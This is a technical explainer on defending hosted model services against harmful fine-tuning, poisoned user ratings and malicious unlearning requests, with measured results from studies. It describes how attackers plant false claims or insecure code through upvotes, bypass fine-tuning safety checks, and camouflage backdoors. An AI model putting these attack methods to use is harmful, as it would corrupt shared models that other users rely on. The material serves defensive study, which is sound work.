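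Nguyen and colleagues tested a defence called Antibody on Llama-2-7B with four kinds of customer task. In their default set-up, a fifth of the training examples were harmful. They then sent the tuned models 699 malicious prompts and used a moderation model to check the answers. On average, it flagged 33.6% of answers after ordinary fine-tuning, 7.0% with Antibody, and 15.3% with the next-best defence, an earlier method called Lisa. Accuracy on the customers' tasks averaged 63.5% with Antibody and 62.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

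The averages combine very uneven results. On sentiment, news topics and school maths, Antibody kept harmful answers below 1.5%. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, 24.2% of its answers were harmful, compared with 11.4% for Lisa. That result comes from a single run, but it matters because many businesses would use similar instructions to tune a chat assistant.

The tests also went no higher than 25% harmful records in a file. If every record in a file is harmful, the shares still have to add up to 1, and the method has no good records to favour. Protection weakened at high learning rates, so a provider that uses Antibody should limit how high customers can set the learning rate.

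Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, took on the case where every record is harmful. Their method, SafeHold, doesn't try to separate good records from bad. The provider chooses eight harmful requests and writes one refusal before it sees any customer data. Each training step then minimises

loss = L_customer + 0.6 × L_anchor + 1.0 × L_refusal

L_customer is the usual loss on the customer's record. L_anchor measures how far the model has drifted from the original model in the probabilities it gives to the first token of its answer to the eight requests. L_refusal is the loss on the complete refusal. Both safety terms are needed because a model can start to refuse and then comply anyway. In one test after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, the model gave refusal a probability of 60% to 90% at the start of its answer for 68 requests, but went on to produce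 harmful content for 52 of them.

The researchers trained five models of 3 to 8 billion weights on 300 harmful examples and then asked them for malicious code. The models complied 95.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 23.1% with SafeHold, and 47.4% with Lisa, which was again the next best method. They had complied 52.0% of the time before any fine-tuning, so SafeHold left them safer than they started. With SafeHold, they also refused fewer harmless requests than they had originally (2.7% compared with 4.3%), and their average score on a standard coding test rose from 42.0% to 48.4%.

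SafeHold still let through almost one harmful request in four, and results ranged from 6% to 45% depending on the model and benchmark. The results also depended on the weighting. For DeepSeek-Coder, harmful compliance was 35% with the weighting shown above, but 70% when the researchers halved the factor on L_refusal and 59% when they doubled it. A provider would have to tune these factors for each model it offers. Since the main experiments trained only on harmful data, they didn't test how well a legitimate customer's model would learn its task, though the coding scores show that the models kept their general skills.

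Both defences require the provider to control the loss function. A service like Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, where customers write their own training loop, can't impose them without removing much of the control it sells.

### Testing the tuned model

Microsoft's second check runs after training and before the customer can deploy the model. The service simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content that it looked for in the file. If the model gives harmful answers too often, Microsoft blocks deployment, tells the customer which categories failed and doesn't charge for the training run. None of the four categories covers malicious code, the harm that Tian and colleagues measured, so a provider that copies the list should add a category for it. OpenAI also sets a pass mark for each category and blocks models that fall short.

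Safety tests for fine-tuned models can break when the provider updates them. In the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reran an old job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed a test that the earlier one had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Providers can catch such faults by running a revised test on known harmless jobs before releasing it.

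A fixed list of questions also misses models that misbehave only under conditions known to the customer. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore used an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that can examine the data and the model together. The agent reads training records and asks the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and adapt it to anything suspicious in the training data. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider blocks jobs that score above a chosen threshold.

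The test set had eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless jobs, each audited 20 times. The table shows how many of the attack audits detected an attack, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

| Tools available to the agent | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training records | 23.1% |
| Records, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% |
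| Records, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% |
| Records, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries of the whole file | 4.2% |
| All of those in the previous row, plus running code | 56.2% |

The agent did best when it could use the file to decide what to ask the model. The drop to 4.2% shows that the results are sensitive to the allowed false-alarm rate. With 100 audits of harmless jobs, a 1% rate allows one false alarm, so a few harmless jobs with very high scores can push the threshold too high for harmful jobs to reach. At a 5% rate, the same tools detected 59.5%. The harmless audits also covered only five datasets, too few to predict the error rate on a commercial service. Some false alarms reflected real problems. For instance, a model tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

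Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs a month and 20 are malicious. At the best rates in the table, the agent would catch about 11 of the malicious jobs, miss the other nine, and flag about 100 legitimate jobs. About nine out of ten flagged jobs would be legitimate, which is a good reason to send them to a reviewer instead of blocking them automatically.

Repeating the audit catches more attacks. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of a job and had another agent read the reports and investigate further. Using only training records and questions, this detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit of that kind cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so repeating the audit should add only about a tenth to the cost of a job. A customer could write records to mislead the agent. The researchers' attempts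 to distract it failed, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

How much these checks achieve depends partly on the attacker's alternatives, since anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune a model with public weights without a provider watching. Some hosted services also let customers download the weights of the models they tune. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes one such service for open-weight models, launched in July 2026. A provider can withdraw a model that only it holds when it discovers misuse, but it can't recall downloaded weights, so it has to finish its tests before the download.

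## Using ratings from users as training data

A thumbs-up gives the provider far less information than an uploaded file, but the provider can store it with the user's prompt and the model's answer as a training record. The provider of the invented chat assistant trains the shared model partly on these records, so someone who plants enough of them can change the answers that everyone else receives.

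Large services train on user ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal in an update that it soon withdrew. Meta's chatbot lets users put a heart on an answer, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a second model to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction and on separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

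In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them. It also ended conversations more often, because people tend to send a heart when they say goodbye. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Ordinary users caused this change unintentionally. The team knew that some feedback was malicious but did little filtering and relied on the safety score to limit the damage.

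### From a rating to new weights

Providers can also train on ratings directly, without a second model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), needs only one rated answer at a time. For a prompt x and an answer y, it measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

r = log( P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) )

The loss depends on the rating:

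upvote: loss = 1 − σ(β(r − z))

downvote: loss = 1 − σ(β(z − r))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss responds. The term z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the old one, so indiscriminate changes don't reduce the loss.

If training makes each word of a 100-word upvoted answer 10% more likely, then with β at 0.1 and z at 0, r rises from 0 to 100 × log 1.1, or about 9.5, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The upvote applies to the whole answer, including any false statements in it.

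Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is a form of preference tuning, so each record is a choice between two answers:

loss = −log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training takes larger steps on pairs of answers that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The provider usually has to show two answers side by side, because a thumbs-up on a single answer isn't enough. Neither formula accounts for who gave the rating or whether the answer is true.

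### Why ratings looked safe

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) explains why providers had reason to think that ratings carried little risk. Thousands of honest users should outweigh one malicious user. The model writes every answer, so users can approve or reject text but can't insert their own. Earlier research also suggested that training on preferences mostly changes a model's tone, style and refusals rather than its knowledge.

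Honest ratings cancel malicious ones only if they concern the same subject. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when users disagree about the same two answers, KTO in its default form favours the majority's choice. But an attacker can pick a subject that hardly anyone asks about, where there is no honest majority to outvote them.

Legitimate ratings also dilute malicious ones less than a service's traffic suggests, because users rate few messages. At one heart per thousand messages, Meta's 100,000 hearts correspond to about 100 million messages. If 100 malicious hearts all reached the training set, they would make up one in a thousand of the hearts, even though they came from only one message in a million.

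Users can influence a model's answers through their prompts, even though they can't write the answers themselves, because models follow instructions. An attacker can write a prompt that lists the false statement as one of the answers the model may give, then upvote the response whenever the model repeats the statement. In Hillel and colleagues' trials, two small open models repeated the planted text in 47% and 68% of attempts, and GPT-5 did so in 43%.

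### What the malicious ratings changed

Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings and mainly trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. Their standard dataset held 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The false claims were about an invented animal or fake financial news. In the code test, the researchers tried to make the model write programs that skip the check on a website's security certificate. Skipping this check lets an eavesdropper intercept data.

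| Planted behaviour | Method | Poisoned examples | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51% to 65%, up from 5% |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 81%, up from 34% |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 100 with 10,000 clean | Multiple choice | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
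| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| False facts | KTO | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open-ended | Little or no effect |
| False facts | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 11% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% |

The result with 10,000 clean examples is the most worrying for a large service, because only 1% of the ratings were poisoned. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for uploaded backdoors. Hillel and colleagues suggest that malicious ratings push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings push it in unrelated ones. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a provider that checks only overall accuracy would miss the attack.

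The results on facts are weaker than they appear. The multiple-choice questions about the animal had two options, so 51% is about what guessing would produce. That version of the attack may have made the model uncertain without teaching it anything new. When the researchers asked open questions, which is how people normally use a chat assistant, the model usually answered as it had before the attack.

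Preventing users from writing answers seems to help. When the researchers wrote the poisoned records directly, 93% of open-ended answers repeated the false claim. Insecure code was much easier to plant through ratings than the false claim was, probably because the model could already write the program both ways and the ratings only had to change which version it produced more often.

The researchers call the effects under DPO and KTO comparable, but the 11% under DPO is far below the 51% under KTO. The lower figure doesn't make DPO safe. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoned pairs making up 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor through DPO, though such attacks usually assume more control over the records. The two methods also work best at different learning rates, so one comparison can't show which is more resistant.

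All of these models were small and learned from ratings alone. A commercial assistant may also train on scores for helpfulness and safety, as Meta's did, and nobody has published a test of this attack on such a system. Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences against their attack, and no other published study appears to have done so. A provider therefore has to base its defences on how the attack works, with some help from research on similar problems.

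### Limiting each account's ratings

The simplest defence is to cap how many ratings from each account enter the training set. If an attack needs N ratings and the provider uses at most m per account, the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. With a cap of 5, the 100 ratings in the fake-news test require 20 accounts.

Such a cap would affect most honest users very little. At Meta's rate, an average user would give five hearts per 5,000 answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of a website that ranks models by users' votes, suggests basing limits on ordinary use, such as the median user's activity.

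Needing twenty accounts won't stop an attacker if accounts are free. Many services ask for a phone number, but vendors sell access to numbers that can receive the verification text. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published by the University of Cambridge in December 2025, gives average prices per verification of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. At the American price, verifying twenty accounts would cost $5.20. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked only 21% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who also paid for the failed attempts would spend about $25.

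Cutting the cap from 5 to 1 would raise the basic price from $5.20 to $26. Keeping the cap at 5 but counting ratings only from subscribers who pay, say, $20 a month would raise it to $400. Most of the protection therefore comes from account verification. However, requiring payment would prevent free users from influencing the model.

Nobody has measured how many malicious ratings it would take to change a commercial assistant, so the cap of 5 is only an illustration. Any cap should count older ratings that are still in the training set, as with uploaded photos.

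### Discarding ratings on dictated answers

In this attack, the planted text has to be in the prompt before it appears in the answer. The provider can therefore measure what share of the answer's word sequences were already in the user's messages, and discard the rating if that share is too high. This will also discard some honest ratings, such as those from people who ask for corrections to a paragraph and get most of it back. The provider can usually do without those ratings, or can handle proofreading separately.

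Word overlap is less useful for code, because a prompt can name an unsafe setting and leave the model to write everything else. A more general check compares the answer's probability with and without the user's extra instructions:

gap = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | question alone)

A large gap means that the answer depended on something the user supplied. An ordinary request to summarize a pasted report also produces a large gap, so the gap is better for choosing ratings to review than for rejecting them automatically. For code, the provider can run a security scanner on upvoted programs and drop any that fail, whatever the prompt contained.

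Removing duplicate prompts would help less. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack worked about as well with several wordings of a prompt as with one, and slightly better on open-ended questions.

### Requiring agreement between accounts

A provider could refuse to train on a new claim until, for example, ten unrelated accounts have approved answers containing it. This stops an attack from a single account. An attacker with 20 accounts would still succeed unless the provider could tell that they were related, so this defence depends on account verification. The rule would also discard honest ratings, especially on obscure subjects and in less common languages, where there may never be ten raters.

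The closest tests come from Chatbot Arena, the website in the leaderboard study, where votes rank models but don't train them. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated several attacks and defences. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack. A test for unusual voting patterns caught a more sophisticated attack, but when the attacker made about 20% of the votes normal, detection fell to 20% and the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain. The strongest attacks still lifted a model by six or seven places when the defence discarded votes that contradicted past results.

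Someone attacking a chat assistant could hide in the same way by rating ordinary answers honestly, but if the service caps ratings per account, the honest ratings count toward the limit. With a cap of five, an attacker who submits one honest rating from each account has four left for the attack, so 100 malicious ratings require 25 accounts instead of 20.

The provider can also give doubtful raters less weight instead of excluding them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and weights their ratings by it. This method deals with honest disagreement, and an attacker might earn a good reliability score by rating honestly for a while. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses deliberate attacks and identifies a gap in research on defending this kind of training. But it assumes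 that the attacker reverses labels on existing pairs, whereas a user of a chat assistant can create new records.

Excluding raters can change the model even when nobody is attacking it. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A provider that filters raters should therefore check which opinions it has removed, as well as how many accounts.

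### Keeping ratings away from facts

Ratings are a poor source of facts, since people often ask questions because they don't know the answers. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model was bad at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and considered it useful only for tone and style. A provider that uses ratings only for tone loses little and gives attackers much less opportunity.

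KTO and DPO train on whole answers, so it takes some work to separate users' preferences about tone from their judgments about facts. The provider can leave out ratings from conversations that contain code, news or medical advice. It can also show users two answers that make the same claims in different tones, so that choosing one doesn't favor any claim over another.

For code and mathematics, automatic checks can replace ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule computes the reward, training uses no outside preference labels that a malicious rater could corrupt. For code, the reward also needs a security test, because a program that skips the certificate check may still produce the correct output. Most factual questions can't be checked by a fixed rule, so the provider needs trusted sources or paid experts for those.

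Sorting conversations by content will sometimes fail. A friendly role-play can contain a false claim about a real company, and a filter that looks for news questions may let the rating of that conversation through. The cap and the account checks should therefore apply to every rating, including those that seem to concern only tone.

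## Checking that a deletion request names data the model was trained on

The definition of unlearning assumes that the forget set D_F is part of the training set D:

D_F ⊆ D

Researchers seldom have to check that a deletion request names training data, because they draw the forget set from their own training data, whereas a hosted service receives it from strangers. Suppose the invented photo service let people upload copies of the photos they wanted removed, and ran an approximate unlearning algorithm on those copies. Anyone who could submit a request could then change the shared model by uploading pictures it was never trained on.

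### Unlearning data that was never there

With exact unlearning, a request to delete records X that were never in the training set D wastes computing time but doesn't damage the model. Removing X leaves D unchanged (D \ X = D), so retraining produces an equivalent model.

Approximate unlearning calculates a change to the weights from the submitted record, and makes that change whether or not there is anything to undo. Take the earlier delivery-time model, which multiplies a parcel's distance by w, with w at 2. Somebody asks the provider to remove a parcel that took 30 days to go 100 kilometres, although the provider never trained on such a parcel. The gradient is 2 − 30 = −28, so one step of gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.1 gives

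w = 2 + 0.1 × (−28) = −0.8

The model now estimates that parcels arrive before they are sent. If the provider had trained on the parcel, the training step would have raised w to 4.8, and the backward step would have lowered it to 2.28, close to where it started. The size of the backward step also depends on the submitted record, so whoever invents the record controls how far w moves.

A simple range check would catch a record of a parcel that takes 30 days to go 100 kilometres, but a harmful record can also be very close to a genuine one. *Unlearn and Burn* proves this for a simple linear model. Each record is a vector x of length about 1, with a label y of +1 or −1. The model's weights h are the sum of y·x over all n training records. The provider deletes a record by subtracting its y·x from h, which for a genuine record gives exactly the model that retraining without it would give.

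Suppose an attacker requests the deletion of m records after shifting each one by a small distance ε, in the direction that makes the provider also subtract a little of h. Together, the shifts subtract a length of mε from h, which is only about √n long. Once m exceeds about √n/ε, the weights point the opposite way and the model misclassifies every remaining record. With 10,000 training records and shifts of 0.5, slightly more than 200 altered records are enough. The proof covers only linear models trained on data with far more features than records, so the evidence for neural networks has to come from experiments.

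### Altered pictures in *Unlearn and Burn*

The researchers tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took 10, 20, 50 or 100 genuine training pictures, altered the pixels, and submitted the altered versions for unlearning. The attacker looks for the pictures X that make the updated model perform as badly as possible on the data that should stay:

maximise over X: L_R( U(θ, D, X) )

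Here U(θ, D, X) is the updated model and L_R is its loss on the retain set. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel would affect that loss and adjust the pixels accordingly. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate these effects by trying small random changes.

The table shows the results for plain gradient ascent. Each figure is the average drop in accuracy on the retain set, in percentage points, compared with an honest request for the same number of pictures.

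| Pictures in the request | CIFAR-10, with weights | CIFAR-10, without weights | ImageNet, with weights | ImageNet, without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

Honest requests barely affected the CIFAR-10 model, which still classified 98% to 99% of the retain set correctly. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. When the attacker had the model's weights, the attack on CIFAR-10 took just over a minute on a graphics processor.

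These averages use the best attack settings the researchers found, but worse results are possible. With ten ImageNet pictures, the attack that didn't use the model's weights did more damage than the attack that used them, even though an attacker with the weights could run either.

The other two unlearning methods are meant to protect the retain set. One combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and the other penalises changes to the model's output probabilities on it. Neither helped much, as the largest drops were still between 89 and 97 points across both datasets and all four request sizes. The attacker also didn't need to know which of the three methods the provider used. When the researchers designed 20 CIFAR-10 pictures for one method and submitted them to another, the largest drops were still over 90 points.

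For CIFAR-10 attacks made without access to the weights, the 8.5% accuracy in the paper's abstract doesn't match its detailed results, where test accuracy falls by at most 38 points. Test accuracy was about 87% after honest requests, so the attacked model would still have been right about half the time. The ImageNet results are a better reason not to rely on keeping the weights secret, since test accuracy there fell by as much as 86 points.

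Even so, the attack without weights needs much more than ordinary queries, because the attacker has to judge each trial change by the loss on the retained data after the provider has unlearned the trial pictures. In the researchers' timed runs, the search took 1,000 rounds with at least two trials each. No sensible provider would run thousands of trial deletions for a user and reset the model after each.

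A more realistic attacker would prepare the pictures on a surrogate model. The researchers did this with their own CIFAR-10 model, then submitted the pictures to the target. Accuracy fell by an average of 48 points with ten pictures but only 4 points with 100, so the request small enough to look routine did more damage.

### Why comparing pictures failed

A provider could try to catch altered pictures by comparing each one with its stored training data. *Unlearn and Burn* tests six ways to do this:

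- Four image hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet), which give similar codes to pictures that look similar.
- LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the pictures.
- The direct difference between the pixels.

In each case, the provider rejects a picture if it is too far from the nearest stored one. But honest users often don't have the original file, because photo programs and messaging apps compress pictures again when they save or send them. The check has to allow for these recompressed copies, so the researchers imitated them by saving the originals as JPEG files at different quality levels.

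Each check's score was how often it placed an attack picture farther from the stored original than an honest copy. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Most checks scored above 0.7 when the attacker could alter the pictures freely. When the attacker kept the alterations small, most scores fell, often to well below 0.5, and the attack lost only a little of its strength. LPIPS went from one of the best checks to the worst. A score below 0.5 means that the attack pictures were usually closer to the originals than the honest copies were, so a threshold loose enough for honest users would let the attack through.

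An ordinary file fingerprint would reject every altered picture, since changing one pixel changes the fingerprint, but it would also reject honest users' copies that an app had compressed. No threshold on how much a picture may change can reliably separate harmful requests from honest ones, because the damage depends on how the change affects the gradient rather than on its size.

### Deleting the stored copy

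The provider can use an uploaded picture only to search its own training data, and then run the unlearning algorithm on the stored picture it finds. This way, it doesn't have to decide whether the upload has been tampered with. If an attacker sends an altered version of a genuine photo, the provider unlearns the stored original and the alterations never reach the algorithm.

The same protection applies to text. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes deletion requests against language models that write out their reasoning. The requests are designed to make the updated model answer chosen questions wrongly, with convincing explanations. In one version, the attacker adds the same 20 tokens to every record in the request, which the researchers say generally works better than choosing among unaltered records.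 The provider's stored copy wouldn't contain those tokens, so the altered records wouldn't match it.

This check doesn't stop a requester from choosing which genuine records to delete. *Unlearn and Burn* tested 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 pictures, unlearning each set separately by gradient ascent. The error rate on the retained data was 3.8% after unlearning a typical set, but 30.9% after unlearning the worst one. An attacker could deliberately look for such a set. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) found that well-chosen deletions can do harm even when the provider retrains from scratch.

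The sets were random, so an honest user could also submit a harmful one by accident. If one set in 3,000 is that bad, a service that handles 10,000 such requests a month, one at a time, would expect about three a month without any attacker. Gradient ascent is therefore a reliability problem for the provider as well as a security problem.

### When the host has no training data

The company that runs a model can't check a deletion request against a stored copy of the training data if it doesn't have one. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, where a developer trains the model and gives a separate host the weights and a test set. The host may not want the training data, since contributors may object to another company storing it and data protection law makes holding it a burden. People who want their data removed upload it to the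 host, which makes the model unlearn whatever they send.

The researchers called it over-unlearning when an altered request left the model less accurate than an honest request for the same records would have. Their attacker could only query the model and see the probability of each label. The simplest attack mixed each picture with one from another class, but it worked only on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack altered each picture until the model gave two labels almost equal probability. Unlearning such pictures shifts the boundary between the two labels.

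In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker asked the host to unlearn 400 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of those in the training set. Before unlearning, the model recognised 87.8% of aeroplanes in the test set. An honest request reduced this to 81.7%, and a request with altered pictures reduced it to about 29.5%. With 2,000 altered pictures, the rate fell to around 2%. Much of the damage was not visible in overall accuracy, which was 73.5% after the altered request for 400 pictures and 79.3% after an honest one.

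The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. In another test, the researchers altered 2,000 aeroplane pictures to bring them close to the model's boundary for cats. Of the 878 test aeroplanes that the model had originally recognised, it labelled 378 as cats after a request to delete the altered pictures, compared with five after an honest request to delete the unaltered versions.

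Hu and colleagues found much weaker effects in other settings. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the altered requests lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Changing the type of network reduced the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 from almost 6 points to between 1 and 3. The most severe results also required one person to control half of the training pictures in a class, which would be rare at a large service unless that person used many accounts.

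The host has few good ways to check alone whether a deletion request names training data. The developer could send it fingerprints of the training data, but these could reveal whose data the developer used, and they wouldn't match recompressed copies. Membership inference estimates whether a record was in the training set, but it takes a lot of computation and makes many mistakes, particularly on models that handle new data well. It also doesn't show that the submitted version is the original, so a slightly altered training picture may well pass. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) proposes that a trusted third party confirm a record's presence by trying to recover it from the model, which means giving the model to another organisation.

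In the arrangement Hu and colleagues describe, the developer still has the training data, so the simplest solution is for the host to forward the request to the developer, who finds the original record and sends it back for the unlearning job. The contributor there already uploads the data to the host, so sending the original for one job reveals little more. If neither company has kept the data, the host should not run approximate unlearning on uploaded copies.

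### The order of the checks

To handle a request, the provider can confirm who is asking, determine which records that person may delete, find them by identifier, pass the stored copies to the unlearning job, apply size limits, and send unclear cases to a reviewer.

The service must verify the requester's identity before searching for their data, because the search result is itself private. If the photo service told anyone who uploaded a picture whether it had a match, a stranger could use the deletion form to find out whose photos were in the training set, without needing membership inference. For an account holder, a login and a confirmation through a second route, such as email, will usually be enough.

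Next, the provider works out which records the person has a claim to, and searches only those. For most contributors to the photo service, these are the photos uploaded from their account. Somebody who appears in a photo that someone else uploaded can instead send the photo's address on the service, or a copy that the provider uses only for searching. A reviewer can then compare the match with the person's claim. A request for a chat assistant to forget a person or topic doesn't identify a record, so it needs a different procedure.

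The search is most reliable when the provider assigns every training record an identifier on arrival. The contributor then picks photos from a list, and the form sends record numbers instead of files, so an attacker has no file to alter. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses the same idea in a cryptographic system, where contributors commit to a fixed dataset before training and later identify the records to remove by their position in it.

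Providers often lose the link between data and its authors while preparing the data, especially text, because they split documents into tokens and pack them together without the authors' names. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool that keeps a record of authorship through these steps. In a test on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors, the tool found a contributor's records in about 80 milliseconds. Tracking slowed data processing by 1% to 4% in one common framework and by 2% to 19% in another.

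The benefit depends on how much a person contributed. In a sample of 10,000 records, one contributor had worked on 99. A provider that didn't know which records were theirs would have to discard all 10,000, about 101 times as many as necessary, to be sure of removing their work. But all the records in that test came from pages with several authors, so deleting one person's records also removed other people's writing. The tool can't reconstruct authorship for a dataset assembled without it, so a provider has to start tracking authorship before training.

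Finding the right records doesn't guarantee that the model will forget them. Xue used the tool to choose forget sets for a small language model, and the model could still complete between half and nine-tenths of the deleted answers from partial prompts.

Once the provider has the record numbers, it runs the unlearning job on the stored files and discards any uploaded files. It should also remove duplicate record numbers so that nobody can have the same photo unlearned several times.

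A cap on the number of records in one request offers little protection, since ten pictures were enough to ruin a model. With gradient ascent, small forget sets are riskier than large ones, so the provider should combine small requests from many people into one update. This should make any single person's choice of records matter less, although *Unlearn and Burn* doesn't test mixed batches. Very large requests can also be honest. Someone who leaves the photo service after ten years may want to delete 5,000 photos, and the provider can spread the deletions over several updates without refusing any.

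The provider should also limit how often it updates the model. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes an attacker who sends a rapid stream of deletion requests to a language model. Each request triggers an update, and repeated updates make the model forget far more than the data named in the requests. A fixed schedule, such as one update a week, prevents users from controlling the pace of updates.

Reviewers should handle disputed ownership, failed searches and groups of accounts that seem to be acting together. They should not try to judge whether a photo contains hidden alterations, because people can't reliably see them. While a case is open, the provider can hide the photo and leave it out of new training runs without deleting it. This gives an honest requester some of what they asked for, and lets the provider restore the photo if the request came from a stolen account.

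### Identity, deadlines and refusals under the GDPR

Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about the identity of a person requesting erasure. Routinely demanding a passport scan from users who have already logged in would be hard to justify on that basis, and would leave the provider with another sensitive document to protect.

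The company has to respond without undue delay, and within one month of receiving the request. It can take up to two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it has to tell the person within the first month and explain the delay. A weekly or fortnightly update fits within these limits, but a provider that retrains once a year would need another way to meet them.

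Requests are normally free. If one is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", particularly because the person keeps repeating it, the company can charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act, but it has to prove that the request meets this standard. If it takes no action, it has to give its reasons within a month and tell the person they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

These rules make it difficult to refuse a request on the grounds that an automated check flagged it as suspicious. A person who asks once for the removal of ten of their own photos has made an ordinary request, even if removing them would do unusual damage to the model. If 500 fake accounts each send one request, no account has made repeated requests, and the provider would need evidence that the same person controls the accounts.

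Using the stored copy avoids much of this conflict. The right to erasure covers personal data that the provider holds, so a provider that erases its own record but declines to process an uploaded file has not denied the request. If it finds no record, it still has to reply within the time limit. The reply should explain how the person can correct the search, since they may have used another account or sent a heavily cropped copy.

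### How many legitimate requests a detector would hold

Some providers will still want an automated detector for suspicious requests. Suppose a service receives 10,000 deletion requests a month, of which ten are malicious. The detector flags 90% of malicious requests and has a false positive rate of 2%:

malicious requests caught: 10 × 0.90 = 9

legitimate requests held: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only about 4% of the 209 held requests are malicious. If each review takes 15 minutes, the reviewers need about 52 hours a month to find nine attacks. They would need almost as much time in a month without attacks.

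A second detector with the same error rates could reduce the number of legitimate requests held to about four while still catching eight of the ten attacks, but only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. A second image comparison would help much less, because both would probably flag the same heavily compressed photo. A check on how accounts are linked would be a better second detector because it uses different evidence.

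The detector also misses one malicious request in ten, and a single missed request could be enough to ruin the shared model if the provider unlearned uploaded files directly. Unlearning only stored records prevents an altered file from doing this, however harmless it looks. The provider can then reserve the detector for requests where the choice of records or the pattern of accounts is suspicious.

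## Deleting genuine records that were planted or chosen to do harm

Using only stored copies for unlearning protects the photo service from altered files, but a contributor can still plant photos and later choose which ones to delete. An attacker could upload 100 photos and, after training, ask the service to delete 50 of them. The request is small, and it passes every ownership check because the account owns the photos and the record numbers match. Full retraining doesn't help either, because any poisoned photos among the other 50 stay in the training set.

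### How camouflage hides a backdoor

Suppose a small photo service has a single model, and an attacker uploads two sets of photos:

- 50 poisoned photos of dogs, cars and other things, each with a yellow sticker and the tag "bicycle".
- 50 camouflage photos of similar things, each with the same sticker and the correct tag.

The model gives every possible tag a score and chooses the highest. During training, the poisoned photos raise the score for "bicycle" whenever the sticker is present, while the camouflage photos push it back down. For example, if a photo of a dog gives "dog" a score of 5, and after training on both sets the sticker raises the score for "bicycle" to 3, the model still tags the photo "dog". The model would therefore pass a backdoor test even if the provider had guessed the trigger and put yellow stickers on its test photos.

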